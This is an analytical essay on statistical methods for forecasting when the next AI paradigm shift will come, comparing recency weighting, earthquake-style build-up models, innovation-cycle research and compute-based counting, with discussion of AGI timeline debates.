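Large breaks are easier to find than small ones, but even when a large break came three quarters of the way through the 100 observations, the standard search placed it about 13 observations too early on average. A forecaster with five paradigm shifts has far less data for locating a break.

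Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, reached similar conclusions mathematically. Averaging forecasts made from different starting dates and discounting old data exponentially, as half-life weighting does, both beat weighting the whole record equally for all but the smallest breaks. They warn that the performance of exponential discounting depends crucially on the discount rate. Averaging also had the lowest mean error when they forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, although many of the differences were not statistically significant.

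These studies deal with ordinary measurements, not counts of rare events, but the same calculation can be done for paradigm shifts. The table compares two imaginary histories. In one, shifts come at random at a constant average rate of one every 13.8 years. In the other, they come every 50 years on average until 2010 and every five years since. The figures are typical errors (the square root of the expected squared error) in estimating today's rate, in shifts per decade.

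| Method | Rate never changed | Rate rose tenfold in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights since 1957 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Half-life of 20 years | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Half-life of 10 years | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half-life of 5 years | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Only the years since 2010 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Even after a tenfold change, a ten-year half-life does slightly better than discarding everything before the break, because the extra data reduce noise more than they increase bias. It also adds less error than discarding if nothing changed. No method does well in the second history, where the true rate is two shifts per decade and the smallest typical error is one shift per decade.

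The less the average interval has changed, the more useful the old data is. If today's true average interval were 5.3 years, an estimate from the whole record with equal weights would still have a smaller error than one from the years since 2010 alone, unless the earlier average had been longer than about 18 years.

### Choosing a half-life

A forecaster can best justify a particular half-life by estimating how much a year of AI research in 2010 tells us about a year of research now, rather than by relying on the list of dates. If 2010 is half as informative as a current year, the half-life is 16 years, and if it is a quarter as informative, the half-life is eight years. The number of AI researchers has grown rapidly, as Alexander stresses in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, but with no obvious break date, so this growth supports a gradual discount better than a sharp cutoff.

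Most people will find it hard to justify choosing a half-life of eight years over one of 16, so it is reasonable to average over several settings. It is best to average the probabilities, because averaging the intervals gives a different answer from averaging the rates. The four rows of the half-life table give chances of 32%, 48%, 59% and 69% for a shift within five years, which average 52%.

Averaging over starting dates, as Pesaran and Timmermann recommend for small breaks, also gives 52%. Records that start with the 1957 shift and with each later shift up to 2022 give 32%, 31%, 61%, 67% and 70%. The agreement between the two averages is not extra evidence, because both use the same dates. Different half-lives or starting dates would change either average.

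A third approach is to estimate the half-life from the dates. At each point after 1967, the forecaster computes the hazard from the earlier dates alone, then calculates how probable each weighting made what happened next. A ten-year half-life fits best, but it makes the record only about twice as probable as equal weights do. Half-lives of 20 and five years make it 1.7 and 1.1 times as probable. Averaging the four forecasts with these relative probabilities as weights gives a 53% chance of a shift within five years, almost the same as a plain average. Five dates provide little information about how quickly the rate changes, so a more elaborate model's results would mostly reflect its assumptions.

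None of these methods allows for another change during the forecast period. Pesaran and Timmermann note that early data are less useful after two breaks in the same direction, but become useful again if conditions return to what they were. If a fall in investment brought AI research closer to the conditions of the 1980s, the decades that get little weight under a short half-life would be the relevant ones. If AI systems speed up research, paradigm shifts may come faster than they did even in the last few years.

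### Small advances at the end of the list

Recency weighting gives the most influence to the entries most likely to be mistakes. With a half-life of ten years, human feedback and test-time reasoning make up nearly two thirds of the discounted count of shifts, and they are also the two a later historian might merge with the transformer. If they are smaller advances than the earlier ones, shifts seem to be coming faster partly because the standard for inclusion has dropped.

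A forecaster can allow for this by weighting each entry by the chance that it will still look like a paradigm shift in a few decades. If human feedback and test-time reasoning each have a 50% chance, each counts as half a shift before the discount for age. The table compares this with counting both fully and with leaving both out.

| Half-life | Both counted fully | Both counted as half | Both left out |
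|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 13.8 years | 17.3 years | 23 years |
| 20 years | 8.1 years | 11.2 years | 18.3 years |
| 10 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years | 16.2 years |
| 5 years | 4.2 years | 6.8 years | 18.2 years |

With a half-life of ten years, the estimated interval rises from 5.7 years to 8.4 if the two entries are given even odds of counting as paradigm shifts. Leaving them out raises it to 16.2 years, and changing the half-life then makes little difference. The shortest half-life gives a slightly longer interval than ten years does, because it puts more weight on the nine years since the transformer, which no longer contain any shifts.

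The last column applies to advances as large as the transformer. Recency weighting shortens the estimated interval there from 23 years to between 16 and 18, a much smaller effect than on the full list. At a half-life of five years, the estimate rests on the equivalent of 0.4 events, which is too little data for a meaningful estimate.

There are no recent advances as large as deep learning to give more weight. One of Alexander's readers suggested measuring how long the field took to get from one major advance to the next, which for deep learning was more than 40 years. A single gap is poor evidence, but Alexander's sixteen-year estimate also comes from a single date.

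The other objection is that the cluster of shifts since 2010 could be chance, which the tests for a changed rate could not rule out. This is a good reason to prefer a half-life of 10 or 20 years to one of five.

### The swing in AGI timelines in 2025

AI forecasters may be prone to using much shorter half-lives than these. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that many people in the field came to expect AGI soon in early 2025, after OpenAI had released o1 and o3, the first reasoning models. Their forecasts lengthened again in the second half of the year, and according to Wiblin they ended up even longer than before the reasoning models.

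Half-life weighting gives a rough idea of how much a new paradigm should change the estimate. In 2024, a half-life of ten years would have given an average interval of 7.6 years without test-time reasoning and 5.0 years with it. With equal weights, including test-time reasoning would have lowered the estimate from 16.8 years to 13.4. The new paradigm was a good reason to expect the next one sooner, but not to discard most of the earlier record.

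Returning to the old estimate after a quiet period is harder to justify from the dates alone than shortening it after a breakthrough. While nothing happens, the estimated interval doubles about once per half-life. Someone who halves an estimate after a breakthrough and returns to the old figure after six quiet months is therefore acting as if the half-life were about six months, which would give the transformer almost no weight.

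AGI timelines depend on much more than the dates of paradigm shifts, and people had other reasons to change their minds in 2025. A forecast can reasonably reverse when the evidence does, but good forecasts should not reverse so often that an outsider could predict it, and this one soon reversed again. In a follow-up from August 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says another large shift in opinion was well under way by the time he published the first episode. His example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later.

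Wiblin adds that more evidence of acceleration has appeared since, so forecasters who lengthened their timelines in late 2025 may have overreacted more than those who shortened them earlier that year. With a half-life of ten years, a year without a new paradigm would have lengthened the estimated interval by only about four months.

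## Modelling progress that builds up and is then released

A build-up and release model assumes that something accumulates while the field looks steady, a paradigm shift releases it, and the accumulation starts again. Strain along a geological fault behaves this way, growing for decades while the ground hardly moves. In this model, a quiet year shortens the expected wait for the next shift, whereas in every method covered so far it lengthens the wait or leaves it unchanged. If AI progress follows this pattern, forecasters can reasonably call the next shift "due" after a long lull.

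Unused ideas, unused computing power and unsolved problems might be accumulating in AI. They affect the hazard differently, and none is certain to raise it.

### What might be accumulating

The unused ideas are untried proposals. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, laboratories would turn to them within months of a stall in LLMs. A larger stock would make a replacement easier to find, but laboratories wouldn't look for one sooner, because they start searching only when LLMs stall.

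Suppose LLMs have a 10% chance of stalling each year, and laboratories need six months after a stall to find a replacement. The chance of a shift then stays at about 10% a year however many proposals have piled up, so a forecaster would see a constant rate. That chance rises over time only if a stall becomes more likely as LLMs age, for instance because developers run short of data or money.

Unused computing power mainly affects the size of the next shift. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, Alexander expects any leading laboratory that commits to it to have enough computing power for models as large as the human brain. The later the invention comes, the more computing power will be available. One reader of Astral Codex Ten found this frightening because it suggests a sudden leap instead of the steady progress of recent years. If some ideas work only at large scale, computing power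 can also affect the timing of shifts, and it may be better to count shifts per tenfold increase in computing power than per year.

Another reader doubted that the computing power would transfer, because companies are building today's chips and data centres to suit transformers. But the chips are fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in other neural networks too. The objection is therefore stronger against a system built on explicit rules, of the kind Marcus favours, than against a new deep learning design.

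The idea that unsolved problems accumulate comes from Kuhn. He argued that scientists working within a paradigm keep finding anomalies, which are results the paradigm cannot explain, and set most of them aside. When enough serious anomalies have accumulated, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start to consider alternatives. Critics of LLMs point to problems that could be such anomalies. LLMs don't keep learning from experience after their developers release them, and they need far more examples than people do to learn. One reader estimated the difference at four to six orders of magnitude.

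The hazard rises only if such problems accumulate or at least become harder to ignore. So far, developers have solved many of the problems on earlier lists by training bigger and better models. One reader recalled gleefully pointing out early systems' bad poetry and mistakes about motion in space, but now finds AI's abilities astounding. If the backlog is shrinking, this version of the model implies that the hazard is falling. A single problem that survives several generations of models would be better evidence of a coming crisis than a long list of recent failures.

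### Whether laboratories could switch within months

The main objection to Alexander's account is that an untested idea needs years of work and money before it can compete. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined founders telling investors that their method would match current LLMs after ten years and billions of dollars. Few investors would agree while LLMs offer quicker returns. The reader concluded that university researchers must bring the next paradigm to about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, before anyone else takes an interest.

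Alexander replied that this was roughly what he meant by proposals that laboratories already have lying around. He agreed that the next paradigm is more likely to come from universities, but pointed out that investors often fund strange ideas if the founder is persuasive. Another reader named four well-known researchers, including LeCun, who had each raised more than a billion dollars for companies the reader described as alternatives to LLMs. Others doubted that all four would avoid LLMs in practice.

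The existence of these companies weakens the objection about money, but also the claim that good ideas are going unused. If well-funded teams are already testing the most promising alternatives, each failure makes the remaining stock of ideas look less valuable. The same applies to smaller laboratories that cannot afford to compete on scale, since they have had a reason to try other methods for years, whether or not LLMs stall.

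The time needed for experiments is harder to dismiss. Alexander's view is that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly on building up computing power. One reader replied that researchers also spent those years on experiments, many of which had to follow one another, and guessed that the same work would take at least a couple of years with today's computers. Choosing which proposals to test might take months, but turning one into a leading system would probably take longer.

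A stall might also reduce the money available for the search. One reader predicted an economic crash and a collapse in spending on AI. The reply was that demand for existing systems would keep companies building data centres through a short pause, although a stall of several years would do real damage. Another reader expected no sharp crisis, because the delay would be spread over six to twelve months. Developers would first notice the problem when a new base model disappointed them, and they could keep improving their older models with further training while they looked for a way forward.

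### Renewal models and earthquakes

Seismologists have modelled build-up and release for decades. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the geologist Harry Fielding Reid reasoned that the strain behind it had probably built up over a hundred years, and that the same stretch of fault would take a very long time to build up as much again. His idea leads to a renewal model, in which the process restarts after each event and the intervals are independent draws from one distribution. The Poisson process is the special case in which the hazard is constant.

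*A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities* (Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues, 1999) describes a renewal model with an explicit mechanism. A quantity that loosely represents strain starts at zero after each earthquake. It rises at a steady rate λ, plus random ups and downs, so its level after t years is λt + δW(t), where W is a random walk and δ sets the strength of the randomness. When the level reaches a fixed threshold, the fault slips and the level returns to zero.

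The time to reach the threshold follows the Brownian passage-time distribution, which has two settings. One is the mean interval μ, equal to the threshold divided by λ. The other is the aperiodicity α, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, also known as the coefficient of variation. Perfectly regular events have a coefficient of 0, and a Poisson process has a coefficient of 1. The probability density of an interval of t years is

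√(μ/(2πα²t³)) × e^(−(t − μ)²/(2α²μt))

Ellsworth and colleagues estimated α for 37 series of repeated earthquakes, from tremors too small to feel up to magnitude 9.2. The estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 with a mean of 0.44, and they suggested 0.5 as a general working value. At 0.5, the chance of another earthquake within the first quarter of the mean interval is less than one in 400. The hazard rises above its long-run average about halfway through the mean interval. It levels off at roughly twice the average soon after the mean interval has passed, so an overdue fault is about twice as dangerous as usual, however late the earthquake is.

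Other renewal models give different hazards for overdue events. Under the lognormal distribution, a common choice, the hazard eventually falls back towards zero, while under some others it rises without limit. Ellsworth and colleagues say there are too few data to choose between these models, but enough to firmly reject a constant rate. A later survey of prehistoric earthquakes, *Statistical Analysis of Paleoseismically Determined Earthquake Recurrence* (2020), found that the hazard rises with time in most records, but that a constant rate fits a minority well.

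The choice of model can matter a lot, as it did for Parkfield, California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals averaged 21.8 years, which suggested another earthquake around 1988. Most models gave similar probabilities up to that date and very different ones afterwards. By 1999 the earthquake still had not come, and Ellsworth and colleagues put its chance at between 1 in 13 and 1 in 10 a year. It came in 2004, about 16 years later than the average interval had suggested.

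Seismologists had six earthquake dates for Parkfield, as many as the working list has, and they also knew a great deal about the physical mechanism. AI forecasters have only the dates and a few plausible ideas about what accumulates. In simulations with three to ten events, Ellsworth and colleagues could not estimate either the mean interval or α with much confidence.

Outside events might also change the timing of a paradigm shift, as they can for earthquakes. Slip on one fault can suddenly add stress to another and change when its next earthquake occurs. *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) describes this effect as temporary and strongly dependent on how far the build-up has gone. By analogy, a sudden rise in research funding might bring on a shift quickly if the field is nearly ready, but make little difference just after the previous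 shift.

### Predicting the date and predicting the size

A build-up model can predict when the next event will come or how large it will be, but often not both. Suppose a fault always slips when strain reaches the same upper limit, but releases a different amount each time. After a larger earthquake, strain takes longer to return to the limit, so the size of the last earthquake helps predict when the next will come, but not how large it will be.

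If every earthquake releases all the strain above a fixed lower limit but can begin at any level, a longer wait means a larger earthquake, and the date remains unpredictable. The Brownian model fixes both the level at which an event begins and the level at which it ends, so every event releases the same amount and the intervals vary only because the build-up is uneven.

Unused computing power fits the version with only a lower limit, because it could make the next AI paradigm more dramatic without making it arrive sooner. The working list gives this a little support. Deep learning came after a wait of 43 years, and Alexander treats it as a larger advance than the transformer. Test-time reasoning came after a wait of only two years, and he seems to treat it as a smaller advance than the transformer. The version with only an upper limit fits less well, because it implies a long lull after a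 very large advance, but the transformer arrived just seven years after deep learning.

This is weak evidence, because such lists include many small recent advances, which alone would make the biggest shifts seem to follow the longest waits. But the distinction matters to anyone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, because even if a shift is due, it may be too small.

### Three forecasts from the same wait

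A gamma distribution makes the build-up model easy to calculate. Suppose a shift requires four smaller steps, each taking a random time that averages 1.25 years, and outsiders notice only the last step. The interval between shifts then averages five years and follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4. Its coefficient of variation is 1/√4, or 0.5, the same as the working value for earthquakes.

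After t quiet years, let x be 0.8t, the number of steps that would be expected by then. The chance that fewer than four have happened is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

Under this model, the chance that no shift has occurred is 92.1% after two years and 43.3% after five. If two years have passed without a shift, the chance of one in the next three years is 1 − 43.3/92.1, or 53%.

The table gives the chance of a shift within the next three years under this model, under a constant rate of one shift every five years, and under Lindy's law, which does not use the five-year average.

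| Quiet years so far | Lindy's law | Constant rate | Build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 39% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 53% |
| 5 | 38% | 45% | 73% |
| 8 | 27% | 45% | 79% |

The Brownian model with the same mean and variation gives 58% after two years without a shift and 74% after eight, so the exact form of the build-up matters much less than whether a model includes any. The three models' estimates differ by only 15 percentage points after two years, the current gap on the working list, but would differ by 52 points after eight.

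Five years is close to the average interval since 2010, but the build-up forecast is very sensitive to this number. With the 13.8-year average from the whole working list, the build-up model gives a 6% chance of a shift within three years, compared with 20% at a constant rate, because the accumulation would have barely started. With a shape parameter of 4, the hazard stays below its long-run average until about 57% of the mean interval has passed, or until around 2032 if the mean is 13.8 years.

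The same is true of advances as large as the transformer, which have come once every 23 years on average. Nine years after the last one, the chance of another within three years is 9% in the build-up model, 12% at a constant rate and 25% under Lindy's law. So someone who believes in build-up should be less optimistic about Alexander's forecast than someone who accepts either of the other models. It only makes sense to call an advance "due" once the wait is long compared with the usual interval, and nine years is still short compared with 23.

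### Whether the gaps are regular

If progress builds up at a steady rate, the gaps between shifts should be fairly even. The gaps on the working list (10, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years) are very uneven. Their coefficient of variation is 1.25, compared with 0.5 for the build-up model and 1 for shifts that occur at random at a constant rate.

If paradigm shifts came at a constant rate, there would be an 8% chance that the longest of five gaps would take up at least as large a share of the total as the 43-year gap does. In the build-up model, the chance is about one in 10,000. When each model uses the average interval that best fits the record, the whole record, including the two years without a shift since 2024, is about 60 times as probable under a constant rate as under build-up.

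The Brownian model fits these gaps no better. With α at 0.5, its best-fitting mean is nine years, and 95% of intervals should last between 3.2 and 20 years. Two of the five gaps fall outside that range.

However, this evidence depends heavily on leaving out backpropagation. Counting it as a 1986 paradigm shift lowers the coefficient of variation to 0.77, and the record is then only about twice as probable under a constant rate as under build-up.

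Gaps could also be uneven because the speed of build-up changed. If funding and computing power accumulated slowly for decades and then much faster, even a perfectly regular release would have produced long early gaps and short recent ones. The three gaps since 2010 have a coefficient of variation of 0.54, close to the earthquake value, and the build-up model makes them and the current quiet spell about four times as probable as a constant rate does. But three random gaps at a constant rate have a 23% chance of being at least this even, and forecasters chose 2010 as the starting point after seeing the dates. The list is good evidence against build-up at a constant speed since 1957, but it provides little evidence either way about build-up since 2010.

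### Clusters of basic innovations

Economists have tested a similar idea on much longer records. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that firms neglect radical inventions while their existing products earn good profits, and take them up when falling profits leave no alternative. This became known as the depression-trigger hypothesis. Mensch's argument about the whole economy matches Alexander's about the AI laboratories, with a depression in place of a stall in LLMs.

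*Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) describes Mensch's model, in which a cluster of basic innovations creates a new leading industry and imitators rush in. Firms then turn to improvements and finally, as the market fills up, to superficial changes. Stagnation eventually makes investors desperate enough to back radical projects, and another cluster begins. Mensch supported this with evidence that inventions were spread more randomly over time than the innovations that brought them into use.

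Mensch's critics attacked both the data and the tests. According to *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), Mensch relied on a list whose compilers never meant it to be a representative sample and were more interested in inventions than innovations. Some later researchers used tests that assume a bell curve, which is wrong for counts of rare events. They also split the record into periods using the dates of supposed economic waves, which can pick out busy periods that occurred by chance.

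In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tried to avoid these mistakes. They merged the earlier lists into a new yearly series, counting each innovation once, at its earliest recorded date. They then used Poisson regression to estimate how the expected number of innovations per year changes over time. They compared a basic version, which assumes that innovations arrive independently apart from this trend, with one in which the yearly rate also varies at random.

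The second version fitted significantly better, even with a curved trend included. The yearly counts were overdispersed (they varied more than independent arrivals would), so innovations did cluster. But the clusters did not come at regular intervals, and one burst did not make another more likely soon afterwards. The working-paper version of *Breaking the Waves* concludes that economists who saw such clusters as the cause of long economic waves had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

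These results are evidence against a model of steady build-up, because the counts are less even than chance and the model predicts they would be more even. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the series combines innovations from many industries. If a hundred faults each slip at regular intervals but on different schedules, the combined list of earthquakes looks almost random. Combining innovations from many fields could hide regular cycles within each field in the same way. But it cannot explain why the innovations cluster, which suggests that something irregular affects many fields at once.

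De Groot and Franses found regular cycles in a yearly count of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. Their best model combined cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. However, a model with five cycles can fit many irregular patterns, and a 61-year cycle can repeat only three and a half times in that record. Silverberg warns that some apparent cycles in economic data are probably noise. Even if all five cycles are real, they would be hard to apply to AI paradigms because nobody knows which would matter there.

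Silverberg also reports that, in his earlier work with Lehnert, innovation helped to predict productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but the economy did not influence innovation in return, at least in their model. If so, slumps do not set off radical innovations, contrary to what Mensch thought. Productivity is an imperfect measure of how desperate firms are, and a few rich laboratories may react to a stall much faster than a whole economy. Still, the closest historical parallel gives little support to Alexander's expectation of a quick response.

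### Stacked S-curves

A technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so its progress forms an S-shaped curve. If a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, the curves stack up, and overall performance can keep rising for much longer than any one technology's could.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. As he understands it, the record covers three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each kind until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. In this picture, the slope of the current curve predicts the next shift better than the number of years since the last one, because engineers have most reason to switch when improvements become small.

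LLMs do not seem to be levelling off, since benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024 than before. If the S-curve picture is right, a shift is therefore less likely now than it would seem based on elapsed time alone. Test-time reasoning may be an example of a shift that followed a slowdown, as one participant in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten recalled that scaling had seemed to stall in about 2024. But OpenAI had a prototype in 2023, so the work began before that apparent slowdown.

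Alexander extends the S-curve picture by expecting the next paradigm to start wherever LLMs stop and to improve at the same rate. A reader objected that this requires an "Invisible Hand" to supply a new method of just the right quality whenever the old one fails. The reader thought new paradigms arrive largely independently of the failure of old ones, and asked why AI had waited 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. Alexander pointed to arguments by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that he had summarised in an earlier essay. The reader found little support in that essay for the claim that a paradigm appears once enough computing power is available.

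The airspeed record shows that a technology can level off without a successor arriving, even after several smooth successions. The latest kind of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976. Alexander explains that nobody had enough economic reason, or the regulatory freedom, to build anything faster. AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue, so a 50-year pause in AI seems unlikely.

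### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the necessary ideas and tools were probably already in place. If this happened often in AI, it would suggest that shifts depend more on accumulated prerequisites than on one person's lucky insight.

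Deep learning is close to a case of independent discovery, since Schmidhuber's laboratory and the creators of AlexNet won contests a year apart with similar networks. Graphics chips had become powerful enough to train these networks, and more than one group used them. This fits the idea that resources build up before they are used, although the groups' work was not fully independent because researchers in the same field read one another's papers.

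Backpropagation is harder to fit to this model. Researchers repeatedly reinvented it between 1970 and 1986, so the idea was within reach for at least 16 years without causing a shift. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that it had not been useful enough for anyone to hurry. Another thought the field could have adopted it at least a decade earlier and saw no sign that a lack of computing power had prevented this. If the second reader is right, an idea can go unused for many years after everything required for it is in place, and the date of its release is partly accidental.

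Simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence for a rising hazard than it looks, because it suggests that prerequisites matter, and these may themselves arrive at unpredictable times. If a new chip or large dataset makes a discovery possible, several groups may make it within a year, even though nothing beforehand showed that the shift was getting closer. According to one reader, an analysis by the writer Brian Potter found an average of about five years between an invention becoming possible and somebody making it. If the delay is that short, the main thing to forecast is when the prerequisites will arrive.

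### What would favour each model

Observing more gaps would eventually distinguish a constant rate from build-up, but slowly. Suppose the average interval is known to be five years, and a forecaster wants twenty-to-one odds in favour of either a constant rate or build-up with a shape parameter of 4. Reaching those odds would take about eight more gaps on average (40 years) if build-up is correct, but only about three (15 years) if the rate is constant, because a single very short or very long gap is strong evidence against build-up.

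Forecasters can learn more from how the next shift happens. The best evidence for build-up would be a clear slowdown in LLMs, followed within a year or so by a successor based on an idea that researchers had published long before. The evidence would be stronger if several laboratories adopted the idea at about the same time and systems based on it improved very quickly while running on existing computers. If LLMs stalled and the laboratories spent several years trying old proposals without success, Alexander's stock of ideas would turn out to be of little use.

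A constant rate would look more plausible if, while LLMs were still improving steadily, a new paradigm emerged from a line of work that few people had thought promising. Another shift in 2027 would also count against slow build-up, unless the average interval is now as short as a few years.

Lindy's law depends on not knowing how rare shifts are, so the best evidence for it would be a long lull in which well-funded alternatives to LLMs fail for unrelated reasons. Each failure would be evidence that large advances are rarer than the recent record suggests. A lull in which nobody seriously tests the alternatives, because LLMs are still profitable, would be much weaker evidence.

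## Counting in computing power or research effort instead of years

Half-life weighting accounts for the growth of AI research by discounting old years, but any particular half-life is hard to justify. A forecaster who thinks shifts come from some input, such as computing power or research effort, can instead count in units of that input and weight every unit equally.

Suppose a set of tyres lasts 30,000 km. Someone who drives 5,000 km a year replaces them every six years. If a new job raises that to 15,000 km a year, they replace them every two years. The yearly rate of replacement has tripled even though the rate per kilometre hasn't changed. In general, the number of events per year is the number per unit of input multiplied by the units of input added each year.

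For AI, forecasters usually use training compute, the number of calculations performed to train a model. They count it in orders of magnitude, assuming that each tenfold increase is equally likely to bring a shift. When training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, the latest year accounts for about 80% of all the compute used so far. If every calculation were equally likely to bring a shift, nearly all the shifts in history would therefore have come in the last two years.

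### The working list in orders of magnitude

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. For earlier decades, a rough assumption is that it doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. The gaps on the working list then look like this:

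| Gap | Years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1967 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1967 to 2010 | 43 | 6.5 |
| 2010 to 2017 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2024 to 2026 (open) | 2 | 1.3 |

Measured in years, the longest gap is six times as long as the gap that follows it, but measured in orders of magnitude it is less than one and a half times as long. The coefficient of variation of the completed gaps falls from 1.25 to 0.64. The Laplace trend statistic falls from 1.85 to 0.76, which raises the p-value from 0.06 to 0.45, so the apparent speed-up largely disappears.

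Five shifts over 18.3 orders of magnitude of growth in computing power is one shift per 3.7 orders, or one per 3.0 if backpropagation counts as a shift. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the working list with the Jeffreys prior gives a 62% chance of a shift within five years. Restarting the record in 2010 gave 61%, but it discarded 53 years of evidence.

This agreement is weak evidence. Moore's law only roughly approximates the computing power used in the early decades, when few researchers trained neural networks on the largest computers available. Anything that grew slowly before 2010 and quickly afterwards, such as investment, would also make the intervals more even, and five dates are too few to show which input matters.

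Past shifts have also caused some of the growth in compute, because a successful paradigm attracts money for more computers, whether or not those computers lead to the next paradigm. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

### Besiroglu and Erdil's argument

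In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two forecasters who count this way. They had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it roughly five years sooner.

Besiroglu argued that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet. In that time AI gained perhaps three major capabilities: playing complex games such as Go, using language well, and abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics. That is about one every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images and sound as fully as people do. But Besiroglu thought that only three or four more orders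 of magnitude were affordable before data centres, power stations and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output.

So if each capability takes three orders of magnitude more compute, only one more arrives before growth in compute has to slow. At fivefold growth a year, 3.5 orders would last from 2025 until about 2030. If compute then grew only as fast as chips improve, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year for the same money, the second capability would come in the mid-2040s and the third in the early 2060s. This calculation shows how someone who had watched ten years of rapid progress could still expect a long wait, though Erdil did not derive his date from it.

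One new capability every three years is the same pace as one every three orders of magnitude of compute only if compute grows tenfold a year. At fivefold growth, three orders of magnitude take 4.3 years, and at twofold growth they take ten. If a capability has arrived every three years while compute grew fivefold a year, each one needed only about two orders of magnitude. At that rate, the remaining three or four orders of magnitude would bring one or two more capabilities.

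Besiroglu and Erdil also count capabilities, while the working list counts methods. Game-playing is on their list but not on Alexander's. A capability can come from giving an existing method more compute or better data, so their rate doesn't show how often researchers need a new paradigm. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu attributed the narrowness of AI agents to "a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Their long timelines could therefore be correct even if there are no further paradigm shifts.

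### Whether compute causes breakthroughs

Besiroglu gave reasons to think that compute drives new methods. The transformer was designed to make better use of many processors working in parallel, and the Chinchilla finding was about how to divide compute between model size and data. Important innovations tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and less often from universities. Erdil added that a researcher 10 or 15 years earlier probably couldn't even have thought of the right innovations, because nobody had yet learned what happens at larger scales.

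Patel replied that two things can grow together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that a shortage of either compute or good ideas can hold a laboratory back, so a badly run laboratory can waste its advantage in chips.

Patel also cited a survey in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much their progress would slow with a thirtieth of their compute. They thought they would make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil was not persuaded, because each researcher would still benefit from the discoveries of people with more compute. Nobody has observed how the whole industry would progress with a thirtieth of its compute.

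The survey exposes a weakness in counting orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the method implies that shifts stop once training runs stop growing, which is hard to believe if researchers still have enormous computers and many untested ideas. A forecaster who expects compute to level off should treat the method's estimate as a lower bound on the rate of shifts, or average it with an estimate in calendar years.

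### Breakthroughs that needed little extra compute

Patel's strongest objection was that recent breakthroughs had needed little extra compute. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more, and the training that produced reasoning models also used a small fraction of the total. If getting models to act independently is similar, it might not need another three orders of magnitude of compute.

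Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. Someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of graphics chips, trillions of words of training text, and ways to make a large model run fast enough to practise on many problems. The final step worked because developers had already done 99% of the work. He expected independent action to look just as simple a few years after someone achieved it.

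Patel thought the situation had changed because developers now had capable language models to build on, while in 2015 they had nothing. Erdil pointed out that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. Researchers tried to extend that approach to mathematics and other subjects, but it did not work well.

Besiroglu's answer is historically plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Every new method rests on earlier growth in compute, so even a breakthrough that used little compute never counts against the theory. If shifts depend on compute, they should come further apart when its growth slows, but there has been no long slowdown since 2010 in which to test this.

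### AI agents since 2025

In 2025, Erdil said that AI could not yet book a flight properly, though he expected it to be able to by the end of the year. His best example of the larger problem was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could give a stuck player decent advice, but when it played the game itself, it got stuck in one cave for 48 hours.

For software, these doubts now look much weaker. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 programming tasks that would take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes similar progress on much larger projects, as long as a computer can easily check the result and the work needs few new ideas.

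Besiroglu had set a harder test, saying he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a newly released game without guides to learn from and complete long tasks well beyond software. In his 2026 review of AGI timelines, Wiblin says that models still struggle with complex real-world work, which researchers test with simulated vending machines and a real cafe and shop run by AI managers. He regards the gap between tidy and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

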